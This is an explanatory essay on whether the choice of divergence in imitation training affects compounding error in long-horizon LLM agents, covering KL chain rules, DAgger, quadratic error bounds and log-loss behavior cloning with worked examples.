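# Does the choice of divergence in imitation training change how errors compound in long agent tasks?

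## What it means to match behavior and for errors to compound

Imitation learning trains one decision-maker to act like another from examples of the other's behavior. Robotics researchers have long used it for driving and flying. Language model developers now use it to build agents, programs in which a model works through a long task by calling tools, reading the results and choosing what to do next. A smaller or cheaper model, the student, learns to copy the behavior of a strong model, the teacher.

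The student never copies the teacher exactly. A small discrepancy does little harm in a one-step task, but in a task with a hundred steps, an early slip can take the student into a situation that the teacher never entered. The student then has no example of how to recover and is more likely to slip again. Researchers call this compounding error. Total loss grows faster than in proportion to the number of steps because early mistakes cause later ones. Training also needs a measure of how far the student's choices are from the teacher's. Several such measures exist, called divergences, and it is not obvious whether the choice among them affects compounding.

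### One repair, step by step

*From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), a paper on training data for software-repair agents, follows an agent through a real bug in moto, a Python library that imitates Amazon's cloud services for testing. A user had asked for the rules of one security group and received the rules of every group. The bug was in a single line of the request-handling code, which looked for a setting named exactly "Filter". The request used names like "Filter.1.Name", so the line found nothing and passed on an empty filter. The neighboring handler in the same file reads such names correctly by calling a helper function, and the developers fixed the bug by calling that helper here too.

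The agent read the faulty handler, then opened the backend code without looking at the neighboring handler. It saw an empty filter arriving there and decided that the backend needed repair. Over the next hundred steps it extended a backend class, edited a response template and broke an existing test. The paper's data-building procedure then replaced one early message so that the agent looked at the neighboring handler instead. From there the model found the helper, checked that other handlers used it, and ended with the one-line fix.

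At each step, the agent receives the *prefix*, which consists of the bug report, its own earlier messages and all the tool output so far. It writes a response, usually some reasoning followed by an action such as a search or an edit, and the environment returns an observation. The agent's *policy* assigns a probability to each possible response given the prefix. The whole sequence is a *trajectory*, and the number of steps is the *horizon*, H.

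### Tokens or turns

The moto example counts the agent's messages and the tool outputs as separate steps, so its hundred steps are about fifty turns. Most papers instead define a step as either one token (a word or piece of a word) or one complete response, and *SeeUPO* (2026) compares the two conventions. Token steps are uneven in an agent task because, as *Turn-PPO* (2025) points out, the prefix grows by one token within a response but by a whole block of tool output between responses.

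H is much larger when counted in tokens than in turns. In the moto example, ten numbered steps took between 4,300 and 8,700 tokens, including tool output. Solved repair tasks in *SWE-Master* (2026) mostly took 20 to 60 turns, and *SWE-Lego* (2026), which trained repair agents purely by imitation, found that the benefit of allowing more turns levels off at around 100 to 140. A realistic H is therefore in the tens or low hundreds when counted in turns, and often in the tens of thousands when counted in tokens.

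For the task itself the unit is irrelevant. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) writes a turn's probability as the product of its tokens' probabilities and shows that both descriptions give the same return. The unit matters once somebody states a bound in H. Take a trajectory of T turns with L tokens each, and a student that errs on any given token with probability ε. The chance of an error somewhere in a turn is then at most Lε. A bound of the form "H times the error per step" comes to TLε either way. A bound with H², like the classical worst-case result, comes to T²Lε by turns and T²L²ε by tokens. With 500-token turns the second figure is 500 times the first, for the same agent doing the same task. (The two bounds also price a step differently: if every step can earn one point, counting in tokens raises the total at stake.)

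### Measuring disagreement at one step

In an invented example, the agent has read the faulty handler and can now read the neighboring handler, run the user's example or edit the backend. The teacher takes these actions with probabilities 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01, student A with 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, and student B with 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01. With P for the teacher, Q for the student, M for the even mixture of the two, and natural logarithms, the common measures are as follows.

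| Measure | Formula | Student A | Student B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | ½ Σ \|P − Q\| | 0.190 | 0.190 |
| Forward KL, KL(P‖Q) | Σ P ln(P/Q) | 0.230 | 0.095 |
| Reverse KL, KL(Q‖P) | Σ Q ln(Q/P) | 0.466 | 0.084 |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M) | 0.068 | 0.022 |
| Hellinger distance | √(½ Σ (√P − √Q)²) | 0.276 | 0.149 |

Both students have moved 0.19 of probability away from running the user's example. Total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the teacher and a student give to any event, is the same for both. But student A has moved that 0.19 to an edit the teacher almost never makes. Reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages over the student's own actions, so the edit weighs heavily and A's score is more than five times B's. Forward KL averages over the teacher's actions, which rarely include the edit. It becomes large when the student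 gives little probability to something the teacher does.

The reverse KL is infinite when the student does something to which the teacher gives zero probability, and the forward KL is infinite when the teacher does something to which the student gives zero probability. Total variation and Hellinger distance are at most 1, and Jensen–Shannon divergence is at most ln 2. Conventions differ by constant factors, which can confuse comparisons between papers. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) uses a Jensen–Shannon divergence twice the size of the one above, and some authors leave the ½ out of the Hellinger distance.

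### From one step to a whole trajectory

The same measures apply to whole trajectories, and for KL there is an exact link between the two levels. Write $h_t$ for the prefix at step $t$, $a_t$ for the response, $o_t$ for the observation, and $\pi_T$ and $\pi_S$ for the policies of teacher and student. The probability of a trajectory under the teacher is

$$P_T(\tau) = p(h_1)\prod_{t=1}^{H} \pi_T(a_t \mid h_t)\, E(o_t \mid h_t, a_t),$$

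where $E$ is the environment. The student's version has $\pi_S$ in place of $\pi_T$ and is otherwise identical, because a search command returns the same results whoever issues it. When we divide one by the other, the starting term and every environment term cancel:

$$\log\frac{P_T(\tau)}{P_S(\tau)} = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\log\frac{\pi_T(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_S(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

Now average over trajectories that the teacher generates. At each step, fix the prefix and average over the teacher's next action, which gives exactly the forward KL at that prefix. Averaging the opposite ratio over the student's trajectories gives reverse KLs in the same way:

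$$\mathrm{KL}(P_T \,\|\, P_S) = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{h_t \sim \pi_T}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_T(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_S(\cdot\mid h_t))\big]$$

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_S \,\|\, P_T) = \sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathbb{E}_{h_t \sim \pi_S}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_S(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid h_t))\big]$$

This is the chain rule for KL. Ke and colleagues use both halves for general decision problems. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, prove it for text that a model generates token by token, and handle texts of different lengths by keeping a finished text in an end state until step H. The same rule splits a turn's KL into its tokens' KLs, so the total is the same whether we count by turn or by token. The cancellation has a practical counterpart in *From Patches to Trajectories*, which computes its training loss only on the agent's own tokens, excluding tool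 output.

Adding a second step to the invented example shows how the two averages weight the same disagreement. Suppose that after reading the neighboring handler or running the user's example, student A and the teacher choose their next action with the same probabilities. After an edit to the backend, the teacher undoes the edit with probability 0.9 and builds on it with probability 0.1, while the student does the opposite. The KL at that prefix is 1.758 in both directions, but the teacher reaches it in 1% of its trajectories and the student in 20%. The disagreement therefore adds 0.018 to the forward KL, for a total of 0.248, and 0.352 to the reverse KL, for a total of 0.817. The gap in how often they reach the prefix is an example of *covariate shift*, a difference between the situations in the training data and those the student meets when it acts.

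### Two choices, four combinations

Each trajectory KL sets both how to compare the policies at a prefix and whose prefixes to use, but these two choices can be made separately. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives a general training objective in which the source of the states and the divergence are chosen independently. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) covers all four combinations of source and divergence and matches each to a known style of training. The figures below are for student A over its two steps.

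| Source of prefixes | Forward KL at each step | Reverse KL at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's trajectories | Behavior cloning: 0.248, the forward trajectory KL | Similar to offline reinforcement learning: 0.483, neither trajectory KL |
| Student's trajectories | Similar to DAgger: 0.582, neither trajectory KL | On-policy distillation in its usual form: 0.817, the reverse trajectory KL |

*Behavior cloning* trains the student to predict the teacher's actions on the teacher's trajectories. For language models, this is supervised fine-tuning. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the student assigns to the teacher's action. Averaged over the teacher's actions, this loss equals the forward KL plus the teacher's entropy. Training does not affect the teacher's entropy, so minimizing the loss minimizes the forward KL.

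In *on-policy distillation*, the student generates the trajectory, and the teacher's probabilities for each next token are the student's training target. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to a chess teacher grading each of the learner's own moves, and behavior cloning to watching a grandmaster play. The company uses reverse KL, and Zhao and colleagues use the term only for that cell of the table. Piskorz and colleagues use it for the whole bottom row, which is more convenient when testing the effect of the divergence.

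DAgger, an algorithm from 2011, shows how easy it is to confuse the two decisions. The student acts, the teacher labels each situation with the action it would have taken, and the student retrains on all the data collected so far. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) classifies DAgger as forward KL on states pooled from all the rounds so far. Ke and colleagues classify it under total variation, because of a guarantee that the total variation between whole trajectories is at most the sum of the per-step total variations on the student's prefixes. The loss they write down for DAgger is also a forward KL, so the two labels differ because one describes the training loss and the other describes the bound in which that loss is used.

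The usual pairings are also partly a matter of convenience. Piskorz and colleagues note that with a single sampled token per prefix, a token from the teacher gives an unbiased estimate of the forward KL, and a token from the student gives one of the reverse KL. A training program that has both models' full next-token probabilities can compute either direction on any prefix.

In the bottom row, the prefixes depend on the student, but the usual update treats them as fixed, so training does not directly reward the student for avoiding bad situations. The loss still has the value of the reverse trajectory KL, but Piskorz and colleagues call the update a "semi-gradient" because it does not follow the full gradient of that loss. Thinking Machines tried letting later tokens count toward earlier choices and saw no improvement.

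### What a mistake costs

A divergence measures how much the student disagrees with the teacher, whereas the loss is the gap in expected reward between them and depends on how the task assigns reward. Under a *per-step reward*, the agent can receive reward at every step, as when a walking robot gets a point for each moment it stays upright. An early fall can lose the reward for all the remaining steps, so it can lose more in a longer task. Under a *success-or-failure reward*, the agent is judged once, at the end. Software repair works this way on SWE-bench, the standard collection of real bugs, where *HE-SNR* (2026) describes a hidden test suite that checks the final submission. *Resolving Action Bottleneck* (2026) also gives its multi-turn agents one reward, set by the state in which the trajectory ends.

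*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) covers both kinds of reward by capping a trajectory's total reward at R. R is 1 for success or failure, and can be as large as H for per-step rewards of up to one point. The loss is at most R times the total variation distance between the two trajectory distributions. In the invented example, that distance is 0.19 after both one and two steps. However badly student A behaves after editing the backend, the distance cannot exceed 0.20, because A makes that edit in only a fifth of its trajectories. The reverse KL has no such limit and can grow with every further disagreement. A large trajectory KL can therefore accompany a modest loss when the reward depends only on success or failure.

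Lower success on longer tasks is by itself weak evidence that errors compound. *SWE-Master* found that the share of bugs solved falls as the number of turns rises. But harder bugs take more turns, and even a student whose errors are independent has more chances to make one in a longer task.

A fair test therefore has to change only the divergence, keeping the unit of H, the kind of reward and the source of the prefixes fixed. It can then measure whether the divergence changes the rate at which loss grows with H, or only the starting point.

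## The classical result that error can grow with the square of task length

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard result: a student with a small error rate on the states the teacher visits can lose an amount of reward that grows with the square of the task length. The result measures error only by how often the student's action differs from the teacher's. Because it doesn't use a divergence, it is a useful baseline for judging what one adds.

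### Counting from the first mistake

Suppose the teacher always chooses the same action in a given situation, and the task gives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the student picks a different action from the teacher at step $t$, given a prefix produced by the teacher, and let ε be the average of $\varepsilon_t$ over the H steps. A developer can estimate ε from held-out teacher trajectories without having the student carry out the task.

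Now run teacher and student side by side, in two copies of the environment with the same random events. Until the student first disagrees, the two trajectories are identical. The student's first mistake therefore happens on a prefix that the teacher also reached, and the probability that it comes at step $t$ is at most $\varepsilon_t$. From there, assume the worst: the student earns nothing for the remaining $H-t+1$ steps, while the teacher earns 1 at each. With $J$ for expected total reward, adding up over the possible times of the first mistake gives

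$$J_T - J_S \;\le\; \sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon_t\,(H-t+1)\;\le\; H\sum_{t=1}^{H}\varepsilon_t \;=\; H^2\varepsilon.$$

The bound grows with H² because the first mistake can happen at any of H steps and can affect up to H steps. If every step has the same error rate ε, the first sum is εH(H+1)/2, about half the final bound.

Language model teachers sample their actions, so there is no single correct action to compare the student's action with. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) shows that a bound of the same order holds with the total variation distance at each step in place of the error rate.

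The argument only works if the student can match the teacher exactly most of the time. A student that outputs a steering angle is always slightly off, and unstable dynamics can magnify the difference at every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) and *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describe errors that grow exponentially in such settings. Language agents choose from a finite set of tokens, so the quadratic bound holds for them.

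### An example that reaches the bound

*Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning* (Janson, 2024), a set of lecture slides from a Harvard course, gives an example with exact values and three states: a start, a good state that gives a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state that gives no reward. The teacher moves from the start to the good state and stays there, for a total reward of H − 1. With probability Hε, the student instead moves from the start to the bad state and stays there for the rest of the task. In the good state, the student copies the teacher perfectly.

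On the teacher's trajectories, this student errs with probability Hε at one of the H steps, so its average error rate is ε. The student also disagrees with the teacher in the bad state, but the teacher never reaches that state, so those disagreements don't count toward ε. The student's expected loss is εH(H − 1). With ε = 0.001, the loss is 9.9 at H = 100 and 159.6 at H = 400, just under the bounds of 10 and 160.

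An older example, by Kääriäinen, is closer to text generation. Sokolov (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning*, works through a version in which each step is one output label and the correct sequence repeats the same label throughout. The student copies the previous label with probability 1 − ε. In training the previous label is always correct, so the student's error rate is ε. When the student runs on its own output, one wrong label makes the following ones wrong until a second slip restores the right one. At ε = 0.001, the expected number of wrong labels is 4.7 in a sequence of 100 and 62.5 in a sequence of 400, compared with 0.1 and 0.4 if errors were independent.

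These examples prove that a student with error rate ε can do this badly, but not that behavior cloning would produce such a student. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in Ross and Bagnell's example, behavior cloning has no loss after seeing one teacher trajectory. They then construct harder tasks where any learner that does not know the environment's rules in advance loses at least an amount proportional to |S|H²/N, where |S| is the number of states and N is the number of trajectories. At a state missing from its training data, the learner knows neither what the teacher would do nor where its own actions lead. If the learner knows the rules in advance and the teacher always acts the same way in a given state, their algorithm MIMIC-MD reduces the growth to H^1.5. The |S|H²/N formula is hard to apply to language agents because almost every prefix is a new state, which makes |S| enormous.

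### The same error rate under different rewards

How much of this growth appears in practice depends on the reward. Suppose that a step is one turn and that the student errs with probability 0.001 at every turn, whatever came before. With no recovery, the first mistake comes at turn $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs $H-t+1$. Rajaraman and colleagues use this sum to explain the quadratic law, and it simplifies to

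$$H-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\big(1-(1-\varepsilon)^H\big)}{\varepsilon}.$$

| Reward and recovery | 100 turns | 400 turns | 4,000 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point per turn, no recovery after a mistake | 4.9 points lost | 70.5 | 3,019 |
| One point per turn, each mistake costs one turn | 0.1 points lost | 0.4 | 4.0 |
| Success or failure, any mistake is fatal | 9.5% failure | 33.0% | 98.2% |

Going from 100 to 400 turns multiplies the loss by 14 in the first row, 4 in the second and 3.5 in the third. Quadratic growth would multiply it by 16. The first row falls further short of quadratic growth between 400 and 4,000 turns, rising 43-fold instead of 100-fold, because an agent cannot lose more than the H points available.

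Error measured by success rate cannot grow with the square of task length. The second factor of H came from the reward the student could still earn when it made its first mistake. If the task gives a single point at the end, a fatal mistake loses that point whether it happens at turn 3 or turn 90, and later mistakes cannot lose any more. The student's failure rate can therefore exceed the teacher's by at most its chance of making any mistake, which is at most Hε. In general, the loss is at most RHε, where R is the largest total reward, so the bound is quadratic when R = H.

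Failure rates can still grow faster than linearly with task length if ε rises with length, for example because the teacher's prefixes in long tasks are harder to imitate. That would be a different problem from errors compounding after a first mistake. A success rate also leaves out most of what happens after that mistake. An agent that makes one wrong edit and stops gets the same score as one that then breaks three other files.

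### DAgger and recoverability

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) to remove the second factor of H. The first student trains only on the teacher's trajectories. In each later round, the current student acts, the teacher labels each state the student reaches with the action it would take there, and a new student trains on all the state-action pairs collected so far. After N rounds, the developer keeps the student that does best on validation data.

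In the general version, the teacher also chooses some of the actions while the student runs, but does so less often with each round. Ross and colleagues found that the simple version often performed best. They tested the method on a kart-racing game, Super Mario Bros. and handwriting recognition.

The guarantee uses two quantities. Let ε′ be the student's error rate on its *own* states. Let u be the most that one wrong action can cost if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards, which is the task's *recoverability*. Now imagine that the teacher controls all H steps, then hands the first step to the student, then the first two, and so on until the student controls everything. Each handover changes one action, at a state the student has reached by itself, and the teacher still finishes the task. It therefore costs at most u times the probability of a disagreement at that step. After H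 handovers,

$$J_T - J_S \;\le\; u\,H\,\varepsilon'.$$

Ross and colleagues prove that after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH, at least one of DAgger's students satisfies a similar bound. This bound adds a constant and replaces ε′ with the error rate of the best single policy on the states from all rounds. The proof assumes unlimited trajectories in each round, and a second version covers finite samples.

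If u stays constant as tasks get longer, the loss grows only in proportion to H. A software agent that edits the wrong file can usually revert the edit within a turn or two, so u is small. If it deletes work that exists nowhere else, even the teacher cannot recover it. When one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u is close to H and the loss again grows with the square of H. This matches Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound, which holds even for a learner that can query the teacher during its own attempts, so in the worst case DAgger does no better than behavior cloning.

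The three-state example shows how ε and ε′ differ. Suppose the teacher's action in the bad state leads straight back to the good one, so u = 1. The student's training data never included this action, so the student stays in the bad state and errs at every step. Its error rate on its own states is therefore Hε, H times its rate on the teacher's states. Putting u = 1 and ε′ = Hε into the new bound gives H²ε again. DAgger helps because it adds the bad state to the training data. Once the student has learned to return to the good state, it loses only one step after a wrong first move, and the expected loss falls to Hε.

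With a success-or-failure reward, u is at most 1 and behavior cloning's error bound is already linear in task length, so there is no quadratic growth for DAgger to remove. DAgger can still improve the constant if the teacher could rescue most failing trajectories and the student makes few mistakes in the states it reaches itself.

DAgger changes whose states the student trains on and can keep the same loss at each state. Other comparisons change both the states and the loss. Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, tested behavior cloning, DAgger and GAIL, which trains a second network to tell the student's behavior from the teacher's. On three simulated walking tasks, behavior cloning fell behind the teacher fastest as they raised the weight on later rewards, which lengthens the effective horizon. They suggest that the difference between behavior cloning and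 GAIL can come from the divergence, since behavior cloning uses KL and GAIL uses Jensen–Shannon. But GAIL also lets the student act in the environment, for about three million steps in these experiments, and DAgger beat behavior cloning without changing the loss. The divergence may have contributed, but this experiment cannot isolate its effect.

In their theory, the bound for GAIL has one factor of the horizon, while the bound for behavior cloning has two. However, GAIL's divergence compares the states and actions that each policy visits, so it already includes any drift, which similarly complicates the comparison.

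### From KL to reward

A bound in terms of KL needs one more tool. Pinsker's inequality states that the total variation distance between two distributions is at most √(KL/2). Total variation is symmetric, so the inequality holds for both directions of KL. By the chain rule, the KL between whole trajectories is Hk, where k is the average KL per step. The loss is at most R times the total variation between trajectories, so

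$$|J_T-J_S|\;\le\; R\,\sqrt{\frac{Hk}{2}}.$$

The average k is taken over the teacher's prefixes for forward KL and over the student's for reverse KL. The rest of the formula is the same, so if k stays fixed, both directions give the same growth, which is √H when only final success counts and H^1.5 when every step can add a point to the score.

Student A from the earlier invented example had a forward trajectory KL of 0.248 over two steps and a reverse trajectory KL of 0.817. With R = 1, the formula limits its loss to 0.352 using the forward KL and 0.639 using the reverse KL. The true total variation is 0.19. Both limits are correct, but they describe the same student, so the lower limit is not evidence that training on forward KL would have produced a better student.

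For small errors, the bound that grows with √H is weaker than Hε, even though it grows more slowly. The earlier student, which errs once in a thousand turns while its teacher never varies, has a forward KL of about 0.001 per turn. This limits its failure rate to 22.4% at 100 turns and 44.7% at 400. Adding up the error rates gives limits of 10% and 40%, and the true values were 9.5% and 33.0%. The square root makes Pinsker's inequality loose when the divergence is small, and the later analysis of log loss avoids this by using Hellinger distance. Reverse KL is infinite here because the student sometimes does what the teacher never does, so it gives no guarantee.

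The bound also depends on where the inequality is applied. Xu and colleagues apply it at each step and then multiply by the horizon squared. For a task of fixed length, the same approach gives R·H·√(k/2), which is larger than the trajectory bound by a factor of √H. At k = 0.001 and 100 turns, the resulting bound on failure probability is 2.24, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. However, the step-by-step version applies more widely, since it covers reverse KL on the teacher's prefixes and forward KL on the student's, neither of which is a trajectory KL.

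All of these rates assume that k stays constant as H grows, which depends partly on whose prefixes are used. The value of k reflects what the student does after leaving the teacher's path only if it is measured on the student's prefixes. In that case, if the student disagrees more with the teacher the further it drifts, k rises with H and the reverse-KL bound grows faster than √H, even for a task where the first mistake decides the outcome.

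## Log-loss behavior cloning and the return to linear growth

The H²ε bound takes the student's error rate as given. Foster and colleagues instead bound how much reward the student loses after training on n teacher trajectories. They prove that if the teacher always takes the same action in a given situation, the reward lost by behavior cloning grows only in proportion to H when every step can earn a point, and does not grow with H when only final success counts. For this to hold, the student's model class must contain the teacher's policy (the *realizable* case), and the student must use the same parameters to choose its action at every step.

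### A whole trajectory as one sample

The result concerns *log loss*, the usual loss in supervised fine-tuning, summed over each trajectory. On average, it differs from the forward trajectory KL only by a constant. Because the environment's probabilities do not depend on the student, minimizing log loss also gives the maximum-likelihood policy, the one that makes the n teacher trajectories most probable.

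Developers fine-tune language agents with log loss or a close variant. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) trains web-browsing agents on the teacher's full responses, including reasoning, but its formula divides each response's log loss by the response's length. Foster and colleagues' guarantee is for the undivided loss. The division favors short responses. If the teacher gives a 50-token and a 500-token response equally often in the same situation, the student with the lowest loss gives the short one ten times out of eleven.

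To see how close maximum likelihood gets to the teacher, write P for the teacher's distribution over trajectories and Q for a candidate student's. Foster and colleagues leave the ½ out of the Hellinger distance, so their squared distance is $D^2=\sum(\sqrt P-\sqrt Q)^2$. The candidate can only win if it makes the n trajectories at least as probable as the teacher's own policy does. Taking the square root of the probability ratio and applying Markov's inequality (a non-negative quantity reaches 1 with probability no greater than its average) gives

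$$\Pr\left[\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{Q(\tau_i)}{P(\tau_i)}\ge 1\right]\;\le\;\Big(\sum_\tau\sqrt{P(\tau)\,Q(\tau)}\Big)^{n}=\big(1-\tfrac12 D^2\big)^{n}\;\le\; e^{-nD^2/2}.$$

Now let Π be the set of policies the student could become, and add up this probability over all of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy whose D² exceeds the limit below loses to the teacher's policy, so the trained student satisfies

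$$D^2\;\le\;\frac{2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

H does not appear, because a trajectory counts as one sample however long it is.

The training loss is a KL, but the guarantee is in Hellinger distance. If a student gives zero probability to something the teacher does once in a million trajectories, the forward KL is infinite but the Hellinger distance barely changes. The training data will almost never include an example that exposes this error.

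### From trajectory error to lost reward

For a deterministic teacher, let ρ be the probability that the student departs from the teacher's action at least once in a trajectory. We can measure ρ by letting the student act and checking each action against the teacher's, or by following the teacher's trajectories and sampling what the student would have done at each step. Both methods give the same number, because any trajectory with no disagreement has the same probability under either one. Moving from the teacher's states to the student's therefore doesn't add the extra factor of H that it adds in a per-step analysis.

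Disagreement can lose at most the whole reward R, so the loss is at most Rρ. It remains to connect ρ to the Hellinger distance. The student produces a trajectory containing a departure with probability ρ, and the teacher never does. Considering only whether a departure occurs, the squared distance between the two is $2-2\sqrt{1-\rho}$, which is at least ρ, and the full D² can only be larger. Therefore

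$$J_T-J_S\;\le\;R\rho\;\le\;R\,D^2\;\le\;\frac{2R\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

Foster and colleagues' Theorem 2.1 has 4R instead of R in the middle step, and their final bound is 8R·ln(2|Π|/δ)/n. With a million candidate policies, δ = 0.05 and a success-or-failure reward, the bound is 140/n. About 1,400 trajectories are then enough to guarantee a failure rate within 10 percentage points of the teacher's, whether the task takes 40 turns or 4,000.

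Squaring the distance matters because the trivial bound on the loss is R times the total variation distance. In general, total variation can be as large as D, which shrinks only like 1/√n. For the earlier student that errs once in a thousand turns, R·D² limits the failure rate to 9.8% at 100 turns and 36.3% at 400. These limits are close to the true rates and well below the 22.4% and 44.7% that Pinsker's inequality gives.

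This is consistent with the three-state example, in which a student with an error rate of 0.001 loses 9.9 points over 100 steps. That student takes the wrong first action 10% of the time. After 1,000 teacher trajectories, its likelihood is 0.9¹⁰⁰⁰ of the teacher's, or about 1 in 10⁴⁶, so maximum likelihood would reject it. A second student could keep the same error rate undetected if it erred at every step of a rare kind of task, seen once in 1,000 attempts, because there is a 37% chance that the training data contain no such task. But it would make mistakes in only one trajectory in 1,000, so it would lose at most 0.1 points on average. The classical argument assumes that an error rate the second student could keep undetected would cause the first student's loss.

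The improvement thus comes largely from analyzing whole trajectories. Foster and colleagues prove that counting mismatched actions gives the same rate if the teacher and all the candidate students are deterministic and the student fits its training data perfectly. When the fit is imperfect, they find that an excess of ε in the mismatch count can lower the expected total reward by RHε, whereas an excess of ε in the log loss lowers it by only about Rε. But they average the mismatch count over steps and sum the log loss over the trajectory. If a developer holds the excess log loss *per step* at ε as tasks get longer, the total excess is Hε and the possible drop in reward is again of order RHε. Log loss also has the advantage of working with gradient descent and with teachers that sample their actions.

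### What sharing parameters contributes

The size of the policy class, ln|Π|, can also depend on H. If a student uses separate parameters for each step, so that data from one step doesn't help it learn another, the number of possible policies is a product over steps, and ln|Π| is H times its value for one step. For example, in a tabular task with |S| states and |A| actions, ln|Π| is |S|·ln|A| if the policy must use the same mapping from states to actions at every step, and H·|S|·ln|A| if the mapping can change. This extra H accounts for the |S|H²/N lower bound by Rajaraman and colleagues, whose tasks allow a different policy at each step.

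A transformer uses the same weights at every token and every turn, so language agents share parameters across steps. In the table, C is ln|Π| and C₁ is the same quantity for a single step. The entries give the order of the loss after n trajectories, omitting constants and logarithms of n.

| Reward | Deterministic teacher, shared parameters | Deterministic teacher, separate parameters | Sampling teacher, shared parameters |
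|---|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | C/n | H·C₁/n | √(C/n) |
| One point per step | H·C/n | H²·C₁/n | H·√(C/n) |

No algorithm can improve on the H·C/n entry in general. In Theorem 2.2, Foster and colleagues construct a task with two states, two actions and two candidate policies in which any learner loses at least a constant times H/n. This holds even if the learner can query the teacher during its own attempts, and even though a wrong action loses only one point if the teacher takes over. The learner may never see a kind of task in training if it comes up only once in n attempts, and querying the teacher does not help, because the learner does not choose which task it is given. If it meets that kind of task later and acts wrongly throughout, it loses H points.

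A neural network can represent infinitely many policies, so a measure of complexity has to replace the number of policies. Foster and colleagues show that the squared distance is of order d/n for a simple softmax policy with d parameters. Applied literally to a model with billions of parameters and a few thousand trajectories, such a bound is far above 1. The theory is therefore more useful for predicting how loss changes with H than how large it is.

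### Teachers that sample their actions

Language models usually sample their output, so the two deterministic columns do not apply to them. Sampling makes small errors harder to detect. Suppose a single choice between two actions decides whether the agent gets R or nothing. If the teacher always takes the good action and the student takes the bad one 1% of the time, D² is 0.01. If the teacher takes each action half the time and the student takes the good one 49% of the time, D² is only 0.0001. Both students average 0.01R less than their teachers. Since training guarantees a D² of order 1/n, ruling out the second student takes about a hundred times as many trajectories.

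Foster and colleagues make this general in Theorem 3.1. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bound is

$$J_T-J_S\;\lesssim\;\sqrt{\sigma^2 D^2}+R\,D^2,$$

where σ² measures how much the teacher's own random choices matter. At each step, take the difference between the reward the teacher expects before choosing and the reward it expects after choosing, square it, and average over the teacher's trajectories. σ² is the sum of these averages over all H steps. It looks as though it should grow with H, but it can never exceed the variance of the teacher's total reward, which is at most R². When only final success counts, the bound therefore has no explicit dependence on H. Halving the loss takes four times as many trajectories, compared with twice as many for a deterministic teacher.

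With a point available at every step, σ² can be as large as H², and the loss is then of order H√(C/n). For a fixed number of trajectories, this still grows only linearly with H. But the number of trajectories needed to keep the loss below a fixed number of points grows as H², compared with H for a deterministic teacher. Theorem 3.2 shows that no learner can avoid this in the worst case, even if it can query the teacher. If no single action can change the teacher's expected reward by more than a constant, σ² is at most proportional to H, and about H trajectories are enough.

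The top right entry of the table applies to a language model that samples its outputs and is judged once, at the end of each task. Foster and colleagues likewise apply the theorem to text generation, treating each token as an action and the text so far as the state. If the teacher succeeds with probability p, σ² is at most p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a teacher that solves half its tasks and 0.09 for one that solves 90%.

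Training only on trajectories that passed the tests can restore the faster rate if the environment is deterministic. The filtered policy that the student copies then always succeeds, even if its wording and route vary randomly. Because this policy never fails, the argument that gave ρ ≤ D² applies directly, and the student's failure rate is at most D² on the tasks that remain after filtering. The student can choose between two successful routes in slightly different proportions from the filtered policy without failing more often. The student's model class must still contain the filtered policy, which may be harder to represent than the original.

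### Experiments with longer tasks

Foster and colleagues tested the predictions on tasks whose length they could vary. To try to keep the problem realizable, they gave each student the same architecture as its teacher, but started it from new random weights. They scaled the rewards so that the teacher's average total was at most 1 at every length.

In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, and Beamrider, an Atari game, they varied H from 50 to 500 steps and used a deterministic teacher. As H increased, the loss did not rise noticeably in Walker2d and fell in Beamrider. They suggest this is because longer trajectories contain more examples, since n trajectories provide nH state-action pairs. Both tasks require much the same skill throughout, so a longer task gives the student more practice at it.

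In the experiment closest to a language model, by contrast, the loss rose with H, here counted in tokens, when the number of trajectories was fixed. The teacher, a small six-layer GPT-2 model, learned to complete strings of three kinds of brackets, closing every open bracket in the right order, and a second model of the same size learned to copy it. The reward was 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. Foster and colleagues attribute the rise to the task becoming harder, because longer strings require the teacher to keep track of more open brackets. Their proxy for this complexity, the logarithm of the product of the norms of the teacher's weight matrices, also rose with H. In a driving game with obstacles, both the loss and the proxy rose only slightly.

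This explanation fits the theory, where C and D² can both grow with task length. But the proxy describes the teacher's network and doesn't directly measure how hard the student's learning problem is, so the evidence is a correlation across two tasks. Software repair seems more like bracket matching than walking, since a longer repair usually means keeping track of more files and earlier results. If so, the failure rate could climb steadily with the number of turns even with "no explicit dependence on H."

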